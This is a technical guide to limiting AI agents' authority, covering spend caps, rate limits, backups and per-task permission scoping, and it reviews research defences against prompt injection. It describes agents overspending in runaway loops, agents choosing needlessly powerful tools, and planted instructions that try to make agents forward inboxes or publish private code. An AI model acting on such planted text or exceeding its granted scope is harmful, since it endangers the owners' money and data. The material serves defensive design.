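An agent usually needs several of these limits. If each query returns at most 20 orders but the agent can run 1,000 queries an hour, it can still read 20,000 orders an hour. A concurrency limit alone doesn't cap the query rate. With three connections and queries that take a hundredth of a second, the agent can run 300 queries a second.

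Some settings that look like limits are only defaults. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can give the agent's role a connection limit and a time limit:

```sql
ALTER ROLE support_agent CONNECTION LIMIT 3;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The agent can't change the first setting, but it can cancel the second with one command, because PostgreSQL lets any role change its own `statement_timeout` during a session. PostgreSQL also has no setting that limits how many rows a role may read. The shop can solve both problems by having the broker run a few fixed queries for the agent, with a time limit and a maximum of 20 rows.

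InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a user with no computing quota who, in May, gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent set up five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, though the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. It then ran its setup repeatedly and duplicated everything. The user noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

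Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted in the article, recommends an organisation policy that blocks expensive types of server. That would have helped, but this agent was also creating duplicates. A hundred small servers can cost as much as a few large ones, so the account also needs a quota on the total.

### A bound for repeated actions

Suppose an attacker's ticket tricks the support agent into issuing refunds it shouldn't, and the shop takes six hours to notice and cut off the agent's access. Let *v* be the largest refund the broker permits, *r* the most refunds it permits in an hour, and *T* the number of hours from the first bad refund until the broker or payment system refuses the next one. The agent can issue at most *r* × *T* refunds, worth at most *v* × *r* × *T* in total.

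If the agent also has a budget of *B* per day, it can spend at most *B* on each of the *k* days that the incident touches. Both limits apply, so the smaller one bounds the loss:

loss ≤ min(*v* × *r* × *T*, *B* × *k*)

If an agent can issue ten refunds an hour of up to $50 each, it can refund at most $3,000 in six hours (50 × 10 × 6). A daily budget of $500 lowers that maximum to $500, or ten full-sized refunds.

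If the six hours run from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., though, the budget resets at midnight and the agent can spend another $500, so the bound is $1,000. A sliding window, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, avoids this because it never resets all at once. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) announces spend limits for its AI Gateway, which passes requests to AI models. Customers can choose a fixed or a sliding window for each limit.

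The hourly limit has the same weakness. If its counter resets on the hour, a six-hour period that starts at 9:30 p.m. overlaps seven clock hours, so the agent could issue 70 refunds worth $3,500. The $3,000 figure is correct only if the limit applies to any 60-minute period.

The shop can choose every number in the formula except *T*, which depends on when somebody notices. If the refunds start at 5 p.m. on a Friday before a public holiday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, *T* is 88 hours. The rate limit alone would allow a loss of $44,000. The daily budget would limit the loss to $2,500, since the incident spans five calendar days.

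The bound covers only refunds that go through the counter. If the agent has the payment key itself, neither *v* nor *r* has a limit. A customer can also get more than $50 under a $50 cap, because Stripe allows several partial refunds of one payment. The agent could return a $200 payment in four parts. The total stays within the bound, but the shop may want a cap per order as well.

### Five workers with separate budgets

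A busy shop might run five copies of the agent, called workers, to handle several tickets at once. If each worker keeps its own daily total, the budget bound is five times as large. The rate bound is also five times as large if each worker has its own limit of ten refunds an hour, but it stays the same if they all share one limit.

| Setup | Rate bound | Budget bound | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
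| One worker, one day | $3,000 | $500 | $500 |
| One worker, across midnight | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Five workers, shared rate, one day | $3,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Five workers, shared rate, across midnight | $3,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Five workers, separate rates, one day | $15,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Five workers, separate rates, across midnight | $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The shop can fix this by keeping one total in the broker for all the workers. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which sub-agents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't get a larger budget by creating sub-agents.

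A shared total can still allow overspending if the broker checks and updates it in separate steps. Suppose the limit is $500, the agents have spent $450, and all five workers request a $50 refund at the same moment. Each request passes the check because the recorded total is still $450, and the shop's spending rises to $700, which is $200 over the limit. With *n* workers each requesting a refund of *v*, the overspend can reach (*n* − 1) × *v*. The broker should reserve the money in the same step as the check, before it sends the refund.

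A platform's documentation may not make clear which requests share a limit. Railway lists its API limits by customer plan, but describes one figure the API returns as the number of requests "your token" can still make. A team with several tokens should test whether they share one limit.

### When one request is enough

Rate limits work well when each action can do only a small, known amount of damage. Railway allows Pro customers 10,000 API requests an hour, but a single request can delete a volume. In the formula, *v* is then the value of the whole database, and reducing *r* to one request an hour would still allow the deletion. This isn't a fault in Railway's limits, which were set to protect the API from spam and misuse.

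The simplest control is to leave destructive actions out of the agent's scope. If the platform can't do that, or if deleting things is part of the agent's job, the system that receives the request can delay the deletion, as Railway now does with volumes. Abdelwahab recommends slowing down destructive actions while making recoverable ones fast.

A delay is useful only if the agent can't skip it. If the same credential can empty the trash or shorten the waiting period, the agent can do the same damage in two requests.

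The delay also has to last until somebody checks. A 48-hour delay that starts at 5 p.m. on a Friday ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday. To cover the holiday weekend in the earlier example, it would have to last more than 88 hours. Overwriting needs a different protection because it can destroy the old contents without deleting the file. The storage system has to keep earlier versions, and the agent must not be able to remove them.

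The shop can also set its mail program to hold each reply for, say, ten minutes, which gives staff a chance to stop a batch of bad ones. Once sent, a message can't be recalled. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a budget limits exposure rather than harm. They recommend forbidding permissions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use. Approval by the receiving system suits rare actions, such as closing an account.

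### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against a bad deletion only if the credential that deletes the original can't also delete the copy. According to TechRepublic's *Google Cloud*, Google warned in 2025 that criminals were increasingly sabotaging cloud backups to put more pressure on victims. They may delete the stored data, turn off the backup routine or change permissions so that the victim can't restore anything. An agent with the same permissions could do the same by mistake.

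Google recommends separate networks for production and backups. That helps against an intruder who moves from machine to machine, but not if one cloud credential can delete both through the provider's API. Keeping backups in a separate account is safer. The production system can be allowed to add backups there, but not to overwrite or delete existing ones. The agent's environment should not contain any credential for managing that account.

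The team also has to decide how often to make backups and how long to keep them. With a backup every six hours, a deletion can destroy up to six hours of data. If the team keeps backups for seven days but an agent has been corrupting records unnoticed for ten, every backup contains some of the damage. The retention period should therefore be longer than the team might take to notice a problem.

### A budget may be only an alert

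A provider's "budget" may be a hard cap, which stops further usage, or only an alert, which sends a message while spending continues. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both. With a hard limit, the API refuses requests until somebody raises or removes the limit or the next month starts. To create a hard limit, the user has to turn on enforcement as well as enter a monthly amount.

Teams with older projects should check that setting. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes a time when requests continued after a project exceeded its monthly budget.

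An alert is little use against an agent that spends quickly. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant that involved no attacker. A company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress.

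Billing data usually arrives too late to stop this. AWS updates the data in its Budgets service up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, so an alert could arrive long after the loop had finished. Snowflake, a data platform, lets customers shorten the interval to one hour, but this makes the budget cost more to run, according to its *Cost management* (2025). An hourly update would still have been too slow for the accounting agent.

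Someone with stolen keys can spend just as fast. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. A theft like that could start and finish between two updates of an AWS budget.

Alerts on actions can arrive much sooner than alerts on cost. According to InfoQ, AWS's activity log records the launch of a server or a call to a model within minutes, while the cost may take a day to appear. A team can set an alert for the launch of any large server, but somebody still has to respond.

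AWS can also act when a budget runs out, such as by removing permissions or stopping servers, but these actions rely on the same late data. If a stopped server belongs to a group that automatically replaces failed machines, AWS will restart it or launch a new one unless a second action removes the permission to do so.

### Hard caps are late too

A hard cap also takes time to work, because the provider has to add up the usage and then block new requests. The overspend is at most the agent's maximum hourly spending multiplied by the delay in hours. At the accounting agent's rate of about $50,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay would cost about $8,300.

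OpenAI says spending can slightly exceed its limit. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* suggests that customers set a cap slightly below the most they can afford, because they have to pay for any usage beyond it. How far below depends on *s*, which a rate limit can reduce. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* shows how to cap the requests and tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) that a project can use with one model.

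Google's spend caps became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They use estimated costs, so they work faster than Google's billing reports, which can take more than a day. Each cap applies to one service in one project. Only four services support caps, two that provide AI models and two that run customers' code, so the caps would not limit spending on large virtual machines like those the DN42 agent launched.

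An older, much more drastic method covers everything in a project. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to run a small program that disconnects the project from its billing account when a budget alert arrives. This shuts down every service, including free ones, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will keep the customer within budget. Google's sample script also makes the program's service account an administrator of the billing account. An agent running under the same service account gets that power too, so a team that uses this method should give the program its own service account.

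In September, AWS introduced a spend limit for whole projects. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that AWS is rolling it out gradually, and only to new customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops all the project's resources but keeps the data. If nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data.

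The optional early controls can also delete resources. About four days before a project is forecast to reach its limit, AWS can shut down whatever costs the most. If that is a server, AWS saves copies of its disks and then deletes it. If it is a customised AI model with reserved capacity, AWS deletes the model, and the customer has to train it again. Because these controls rely on a forecast several days ahead, they may not react in time to an agent that spends the whole budget in an hour. Before turning on a spending cap, a team should find out what the provider will stop and whether it will delete anything.

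Limits for individual people and agents are becoming more common. In December AWS announced dollar limits for users and groups in Amazon Bedrock, its service for AI models. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that administrators can block spending when someone reaches a limit. A team should check whether the block is automatic, because if an administrator has to apply it, the limit works like an alert.

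### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should set a hard cap by default and let customers remove it through a clearly worded option. The main objection is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because a budget ran out. Willison expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more.

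That is surely true for a prototype, but it's less obvious for an online shop in the week before Christmas, when an hour offline might cost more than the bill. The shop can put its agent in a separate project with its own budget, so that reaching the limit stops the agent while customers can still buy things. A default hard cap also makes sense because people often leave defaults alone.

### Choosing the number

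A team can set a budget by taking the total from the busiest normal period and adding a margin. Suppose the shop's staff issued six refunds a day last year, averaging $30 each, and paid out $340 on the busiest ordinary day. Adding a margin of about 50% gives a daily budget of $500.

Refunds arrive in clusters. If a batch of kettles is faulty, 60 customers may ask for their money back on the same day. If refunds instead arrived at random and each were $30, the shop would exceed $500 only on a day with 17 or more refunds, about once in 16 years.

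The shop could raise the budget to $1,800 to cover such a day, but an attacker could then take $1,800 on ordinary days too. It is better to keep the $500 limit and have the agent issue 16 refunds and draft the other 44 for staff to check and send. For a predictable peak, such as the returns after Christmas, the shop can raise the limit in advance and set a date for it to go back down.

The agent also needs to know what to do when it reaches a limit. It should put the request in a queue for staff and tell the customer that somebody will reply, instead of retrying or looking for another way to pay.

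An attacker can also drain a budget so that genuine customers have to wait. Parkinson and colleagues describe budget draining as an attack on availability rather than a safety failure. Limiting refunds per customer makes draining harder. If the agent reaches a limit on an ordinary day, somebody should investigate before raising it.

Past spending is a poor basis for a limit if it includes an incident. AWS won't let a customer set a spend limit below a cautious estimate of the project's likely costs, so that normal variation doesn't pause the project. If the previous month's usage was high, that usage becomes the minimum limit. After a month with a runaway agent, the lowest limit allowed may be far higher than the project needs.

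A warning below the hard limit gives people time to react only when spending is slow. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* gives the example of a warning at $300 a month for each engineer and a hard stop at $400. An engineer spending at a steady pace would take about a week to use the last $100, while an agent spending at the accounting agent's rate would use it in about seven seconds.

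Fastly's example also includes a limit of 500 requests a minute. If the accounting agent's loop ran for most of an hour, it made around 250 to 300 calls a minute, so that limit wouldn't have slowed it. When calls are expensive, a team should work out the rate limit from the cost per call. If each call costs $3 and the team can accept losing $90 in ten minutes, the agent should get no more than three calls a minute.

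### Who may raise a limit

The agent must not be able to change its own limits, so its credential shouldn't include that permission. Google has a separate permission for configuring spend caps, and on AWS only a project's owners can manage its spend limit. An agent that uses an owner's login may still be able to change that limit. The team's refusal tests should include trying to raise the limit on a test project with the agent's credential.

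Somebody has to be available to raise a limit when there's a good reason. In Fastly's example, a blocked engineer can't continue until an administrator raises or removes the limit. Fastly advises choosing an amount that is worth interrupting someone over. If the only person who can raise it is on holiday, colleagues may look for another key. The team should name a deputy, and whoever raises the limit should record why and when the limit will return to normal.

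On Google Cloud, a cap that someone lifts by hand won't apply again that month unless they also increase the amount. Someone who lifts it to get a service running, without increasing the amount, leaves the agent with no cap on that service until the next month.

Some limits can also rise automatically. As a customer spends more, OpenAI moves the account to a higher usage tier, which usually raises its rate limits. A runaway agent's spending could therefore help raise those limits. The hard spend limits that customers set are separate from these tiers, so a team should set its own even if the provider's current limit seems low enough.

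## Should permissions be fixed in advance or set for each task?

With fixed permissions, the shop's support agent can issue refunds even when a customer only asks when a parcel will arrive. Some researchers propose setting permissions for each task instead, so that the agent can issue refunds only when a ticket calls for one.

The main advantage of fixed permissions is that people can check them. A team can try the forbidden operations before launch, and the results hold until somebody changes the credential or the platform. If the scope lacks a permission that a job needs, the job fails every time and somebody fixes it. A system that picks from 15 permissions for each task can produce 32,768 different sets, too many to test one by one.

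Whether an action is excessive often depends on what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. In one example, a skill for analysing a code repository also collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to an outside address. That is fine if the user asked for it, but excessive if the user wanted a local summary. A fixed scope can't allow the report in one case and block it in the other. The study found actions that went beyond a user's task in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills.

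Setting permissions for each task is difficult because something has to work out what the task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need. An attacker can also try to influence which permissions are granted.

### Predicting permissions from the task description

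An agent shouldn't set its own permissions, because a manipulated agent might ask for whatever an attacker wants. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a design that sets permissions outside the agent before it starts work.

1. A fixed list for each department sets the most its agents can have.
2. A classifier, which is a separate model, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
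3. Fixed rules remove dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy lets that department combine them.
4. A credential service gives the agent only what remains.

A malicious web page that the agent reads later can't change the classifier's decision. But Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if somebody has tampered with the task description.

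The evaluation, from September 2026, uses 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run itself, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, and a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

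| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision (share of grants that were needed, averaged over permissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Noyan also measured how much risk each layer removed compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, counting the most dangerous permissions three times as much as the least dangerous. The department lists alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding RoBERTa-large, at a slightly stricter setting, raised this to 84.4%. The rules against dangerous pairs removed no further risk, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair.

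The 84.4% figure counts the removal of a needed permission as a success, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan's other figures imply that a perfect classifier would have removed at most about 86%. RoBERTa-large removed nearly that much, but some of the permissions it removed were needed. With both layers in place, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission, with precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either main model met both conditions. Because there were only 100 test tasks, RoBERTa-large's true rate of missing permissions could plausibly be from 14% to 30%. It might be higher at another company, since the training and test tasks came from the same six departments.

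The evaluation has no attack results, because every task was legitimate and no agent ran. Noyan reports that a classifier handled 79% of tasks, which means the permissions were sufficient for those tasks, not that an agent completed them.

Noyan argues that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. For instance, permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants, and it covers both harmless and sensitive data. The argument is convincing for excess permissions but less so for missing ones, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Haiku also withheld needed permissions on only about half as many tasks as RoBERTa-large did, so the choice of classifier still matters.

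### Narrowing freely and widening with approval

A task description often doesn't reveal everything the agent will need. For example, a user might ask an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice, an example used in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). *Progent* lets permissions change during the task but treats narrowing and widening them differently.

1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
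2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The change widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing posts only to that person. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes permission to send email, that is a widening, which the approver can refuse.

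An SMT solver, a conventional program that tests whether a logical formula can ever be true, distinguishes the two kinds of change. It checks whether there is any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If there is none, the change is a narrowing. Even if planted text misleads the model that writes the policy, it can't make the solver classify a wider policy as a narrower one.

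Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads during banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that Progent maintained task completion on both benchmarks, but give no percentages in the text.

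The main experiments approved every widening automatically, to represent a careless user, so those results don't test the approval rule. The low attack rates show that the policy-writing model usually wasn't misled by the planted instructions. When the researchers froze the initial policy on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, so most of the protection came from basing the policy on the user's request before the model saw any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

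*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results may cause Progent's updates to relax its constraints. The approval rule prevents this only if the approver rejects such changes. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so reviewers would at least see fewer requests than if they had to approve every tool call.

Progent checks tool calls rather than credentials. The version that needs no changes to the agent runs as a proxy, so it can't check built-in tools that bypass it, such as a shell.

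### Filtering tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) leaves reading mostly unrestricted and focuses on actions that change something. Before launch, it lists the agent's tools and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, read-only tools are low-risk and tools that make lasting changes are high-risk.

At each step, the agent proposes its next tool calls. If they are all low-risk, it can use any low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it can use only the tools it proposed. If they are mixed, the system allows only low-risk tools and leaves the high-risk ones for a later step. A second model approves or rejects each high-risk call, based on a short summary of the task and its progress. The summary draws on what tools have returned, so text planted there might still influence the decision.

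AgenTRIM's results on AgentDojo, also with GPT-4o, are averages of five runs:

| Measure | Without AgenTRIM | With AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 24.3% | 2.3% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 60.4% | 69.2% |

An agent with fewer tools completes more tasks, probably because the summary keeps it on track. Task completion fell significantly when the researchers removed the summary. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, completion without an attack fell slightly, from 67.35% to 65.97%.

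Most of the successful attacks used the same planted instruction, which told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM counts visiting a site as reading, so it didn't block the visit, and the attack worked about half the time. Treating reading as safe is a weakness because an agent can send private data out as part of a web address. A team can label tools that visit websites high-risk, but agents completed fewer tasks when the researchers gave every tool that label.

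These figures don't show whether Progent or AgenTRIM is better. Both tests used AgentDojo and GPT-4o, but attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 39.9% of the time in one and 24.3% in the other. Betser and colleagues also report that the undefended agent completed 79% of tasks in Progent's test and 71% in their own. GPT-4o is an old model, and current models often resist planted instructions much better without an added defense, so either system would probably prevent fewer attacks today.

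### Leasing authority against a budget

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can borrow others for a limited time. The owner limits what the agent can borrow, and the organisation forbids certain combinations, such as the one ruled out by Meta's Rule of Two.

Each loan has a price per minute, which the agent pays from a budget that refills over time. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

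cost per minute = *s* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

where each *w* is the power of a borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever the budget.

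Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository, and the system charges it 1.5 units a minute for read access and 12 for read and write access together. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. Borrowing only read access for the first 14 minutes and adding write access for the last six uses 93. The agent can see these rates before it chooses, and it can return a permission early to stop the charges.

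In a second example, the agent reads a planted instruction to copy the user's private code and publish it. Before its budget runs out, the agent borrows read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is long enough to copy them. The rule against the forbidden combination, not the budget, prevents the agent from publishing the code. The budget spares the owner some interruptions, because the system combines the agent's further requests into one for 22 repositories. An owner who had asked only for a summary of some issues would probably find that suspicious.

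The proposal's performance hasn't been tested. The examples come from a short simulation without a real agent, using settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. It's unclear whether a model will respond to the prices at all, since several models in Yang and colleagues' study often chose needlessly powerful tools. The time limits, budget and forbidden combinations don't depend on the model's cooperation, as long as the agent can't bypass the issuer.

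### What narrower permissions cost

The studies measured protection more thoroughly than cost.

| Study | Wrongful refusals | Delay | Burden on users | Policy upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | Yes: 23% of tasks with the full system | No | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Only through task completion | No | In part: 6% of updates needed approval | No |
| Betser and colleagues | Only through task completion | Yes: about 1.85 times as long, at twice the cost | No | Only the effect of wrong risk labels |
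| Parkinson and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

If a shop received 2,000 tickets a day and Noyan's rate applied, about 460 would stop because of a missing permission and need staff attention. Loosening the classifier can be a bad trade. At its loosest setting, Haiku left 10% of tasks without permissions they needed, instead of 11%, but its weighted score for unneeded permissions rose from 1.12 to 2.88.

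These refusals are also harder to get rid of than those a fixed scope causes. A classifier may grant the permission for one ticket and deny it for a similar ticket worded differently, so there may be no single setting to correct.

AgenTRIM raised the average time per task from about 5 seconds to about 9. That delay wouldn't matter for a nightly report, but a customer waiting in a chat window might notice it.

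Nobody measured how many hours it takes to maintain the policies. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of access control needs comprehensive policies, and that mistakes in them can break functions or create vulnerabilities. Noyan's classifier took only about 14 minutes to train, but it needed 500 labelled tasks, and a company would have to update the labels when its policy changed. To reduce this work, Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the log of borrowed permissions. If an agent keeps borrowing the same one, the system asks the owner whether to make it permanent. They add that frequent use shows the agent needs the permission but doesn't show that it can safely hold it all the time.

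### A fixed ceiling with smaller grants below it

A team doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. At integration time, the owner can set a permission ceiling, the most authority the agent may ever have unless the owner changes the policy. Each task then gets some part of it:

allowed = *C* ∩ *G*,

where *C* is the ceiling and *G* is what the task-level system grants. Whatever *G* contains, the result can't include anything outside *C*. If an attacker tricks the task-level system into granting everything, the agent gets *C*, which is what it would have had all along with a fixed scope. If the system grants too little, the task fails and somebody has to help. The worst case is therefore no worse than with a fixed scope, while on most tasks a mistaken or manipulated agent can do less.

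At the shop, the $500 daily refund budget would still apply even if the task-level system wrongly allowed refunds on every ticket.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested a fixed limit of this kind by replaying requests that five open models had made after attackers misled them. With narrow scopes, none of the harmful requests succeeded. That result was almost guaranteed, since a working check refuses anything out of scope, but it confirms that the protection didn't depend on the model's behaviour. Adding a separate policy service and tokens tied to their sender prevented no further harm, though such tokens are mainly a defence against theft.

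The ceiling, like an AWS permissions boundary, works only if the system it limits can't change it. The service that issues permissions should therefore hold a credential that permits no more than *C*, so that the receiving system enforces the limit.

Progent supports fixed policies that apply to every task, but if a fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the task's own policy decides. To set a ceiling on what any task can do, a team has to explicitly forbid everything outside it. In the AgentDojo test, the fixed policy only allowed some read-only tools and forbade nothing, so the results don't show how a ceiling performs.

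The ceiling also has to be narrow. In Noyan's evaluation, the department lists left 72% of the weighted risk in place, and an attacker who got past the classifier could have exploited all of it. Noyan tried to reduce this risk by applying the rules against dangerous pairs of permissions to the lists. That removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk in three departments but blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after an agent has used the first, but hasn't tested this.

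An agent that grants permissions to other agents also needs a limit on what it can grant. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to give each sub-agent only the tools and folders its part of the job requires. In a case study about a disputed land boundary, the sub-agents still completed the task. But if the main agent reads untrusted text, an attacker may be able to manipulate it into granting broader permissions.

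### When a stranger writes the task

Noyan and Shi and colleagues mostly assume that the original request is honest. That is reasonable for an employee's assistant, but anyone can write to the shop's support agent. An attacker who wants a refund can ask for one, and a classifier will correctly classify the ticket as a refund task.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a system that makes a risky tool available only when the task needs it and a trusted source has confirmed a required fact, such as the recipient of a payment. Text from an email or web page can't count as confirmation. In tests with seven models, the system stopped planted instructions from triggering the risky tools they targeted. The defence collapsed when the researchers let planted text forge the confirmation.

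The shop can apply the same idea without a classifier. The broker, which already limits the agent to the logged-in customer's orders, could allow a refund only if the warehouse has recorded a return. The shop can test these fixed rules before launch, and they still give different permissions for each task. An attacker would have to fake a warehouse record instead of writing a persuasive ticket.

For an agent with one narrow job, such as checking stock levels, a fixed scope is probably enough. A general assistant that reads email for one task and edits code for another benefits more from permissions granted for each task. A team can start with two or three tested credentials and let the user pick one when starting a task. This is coarser than using a classifier, but the team knows what the agent can do even if the user picks the wrong credential.
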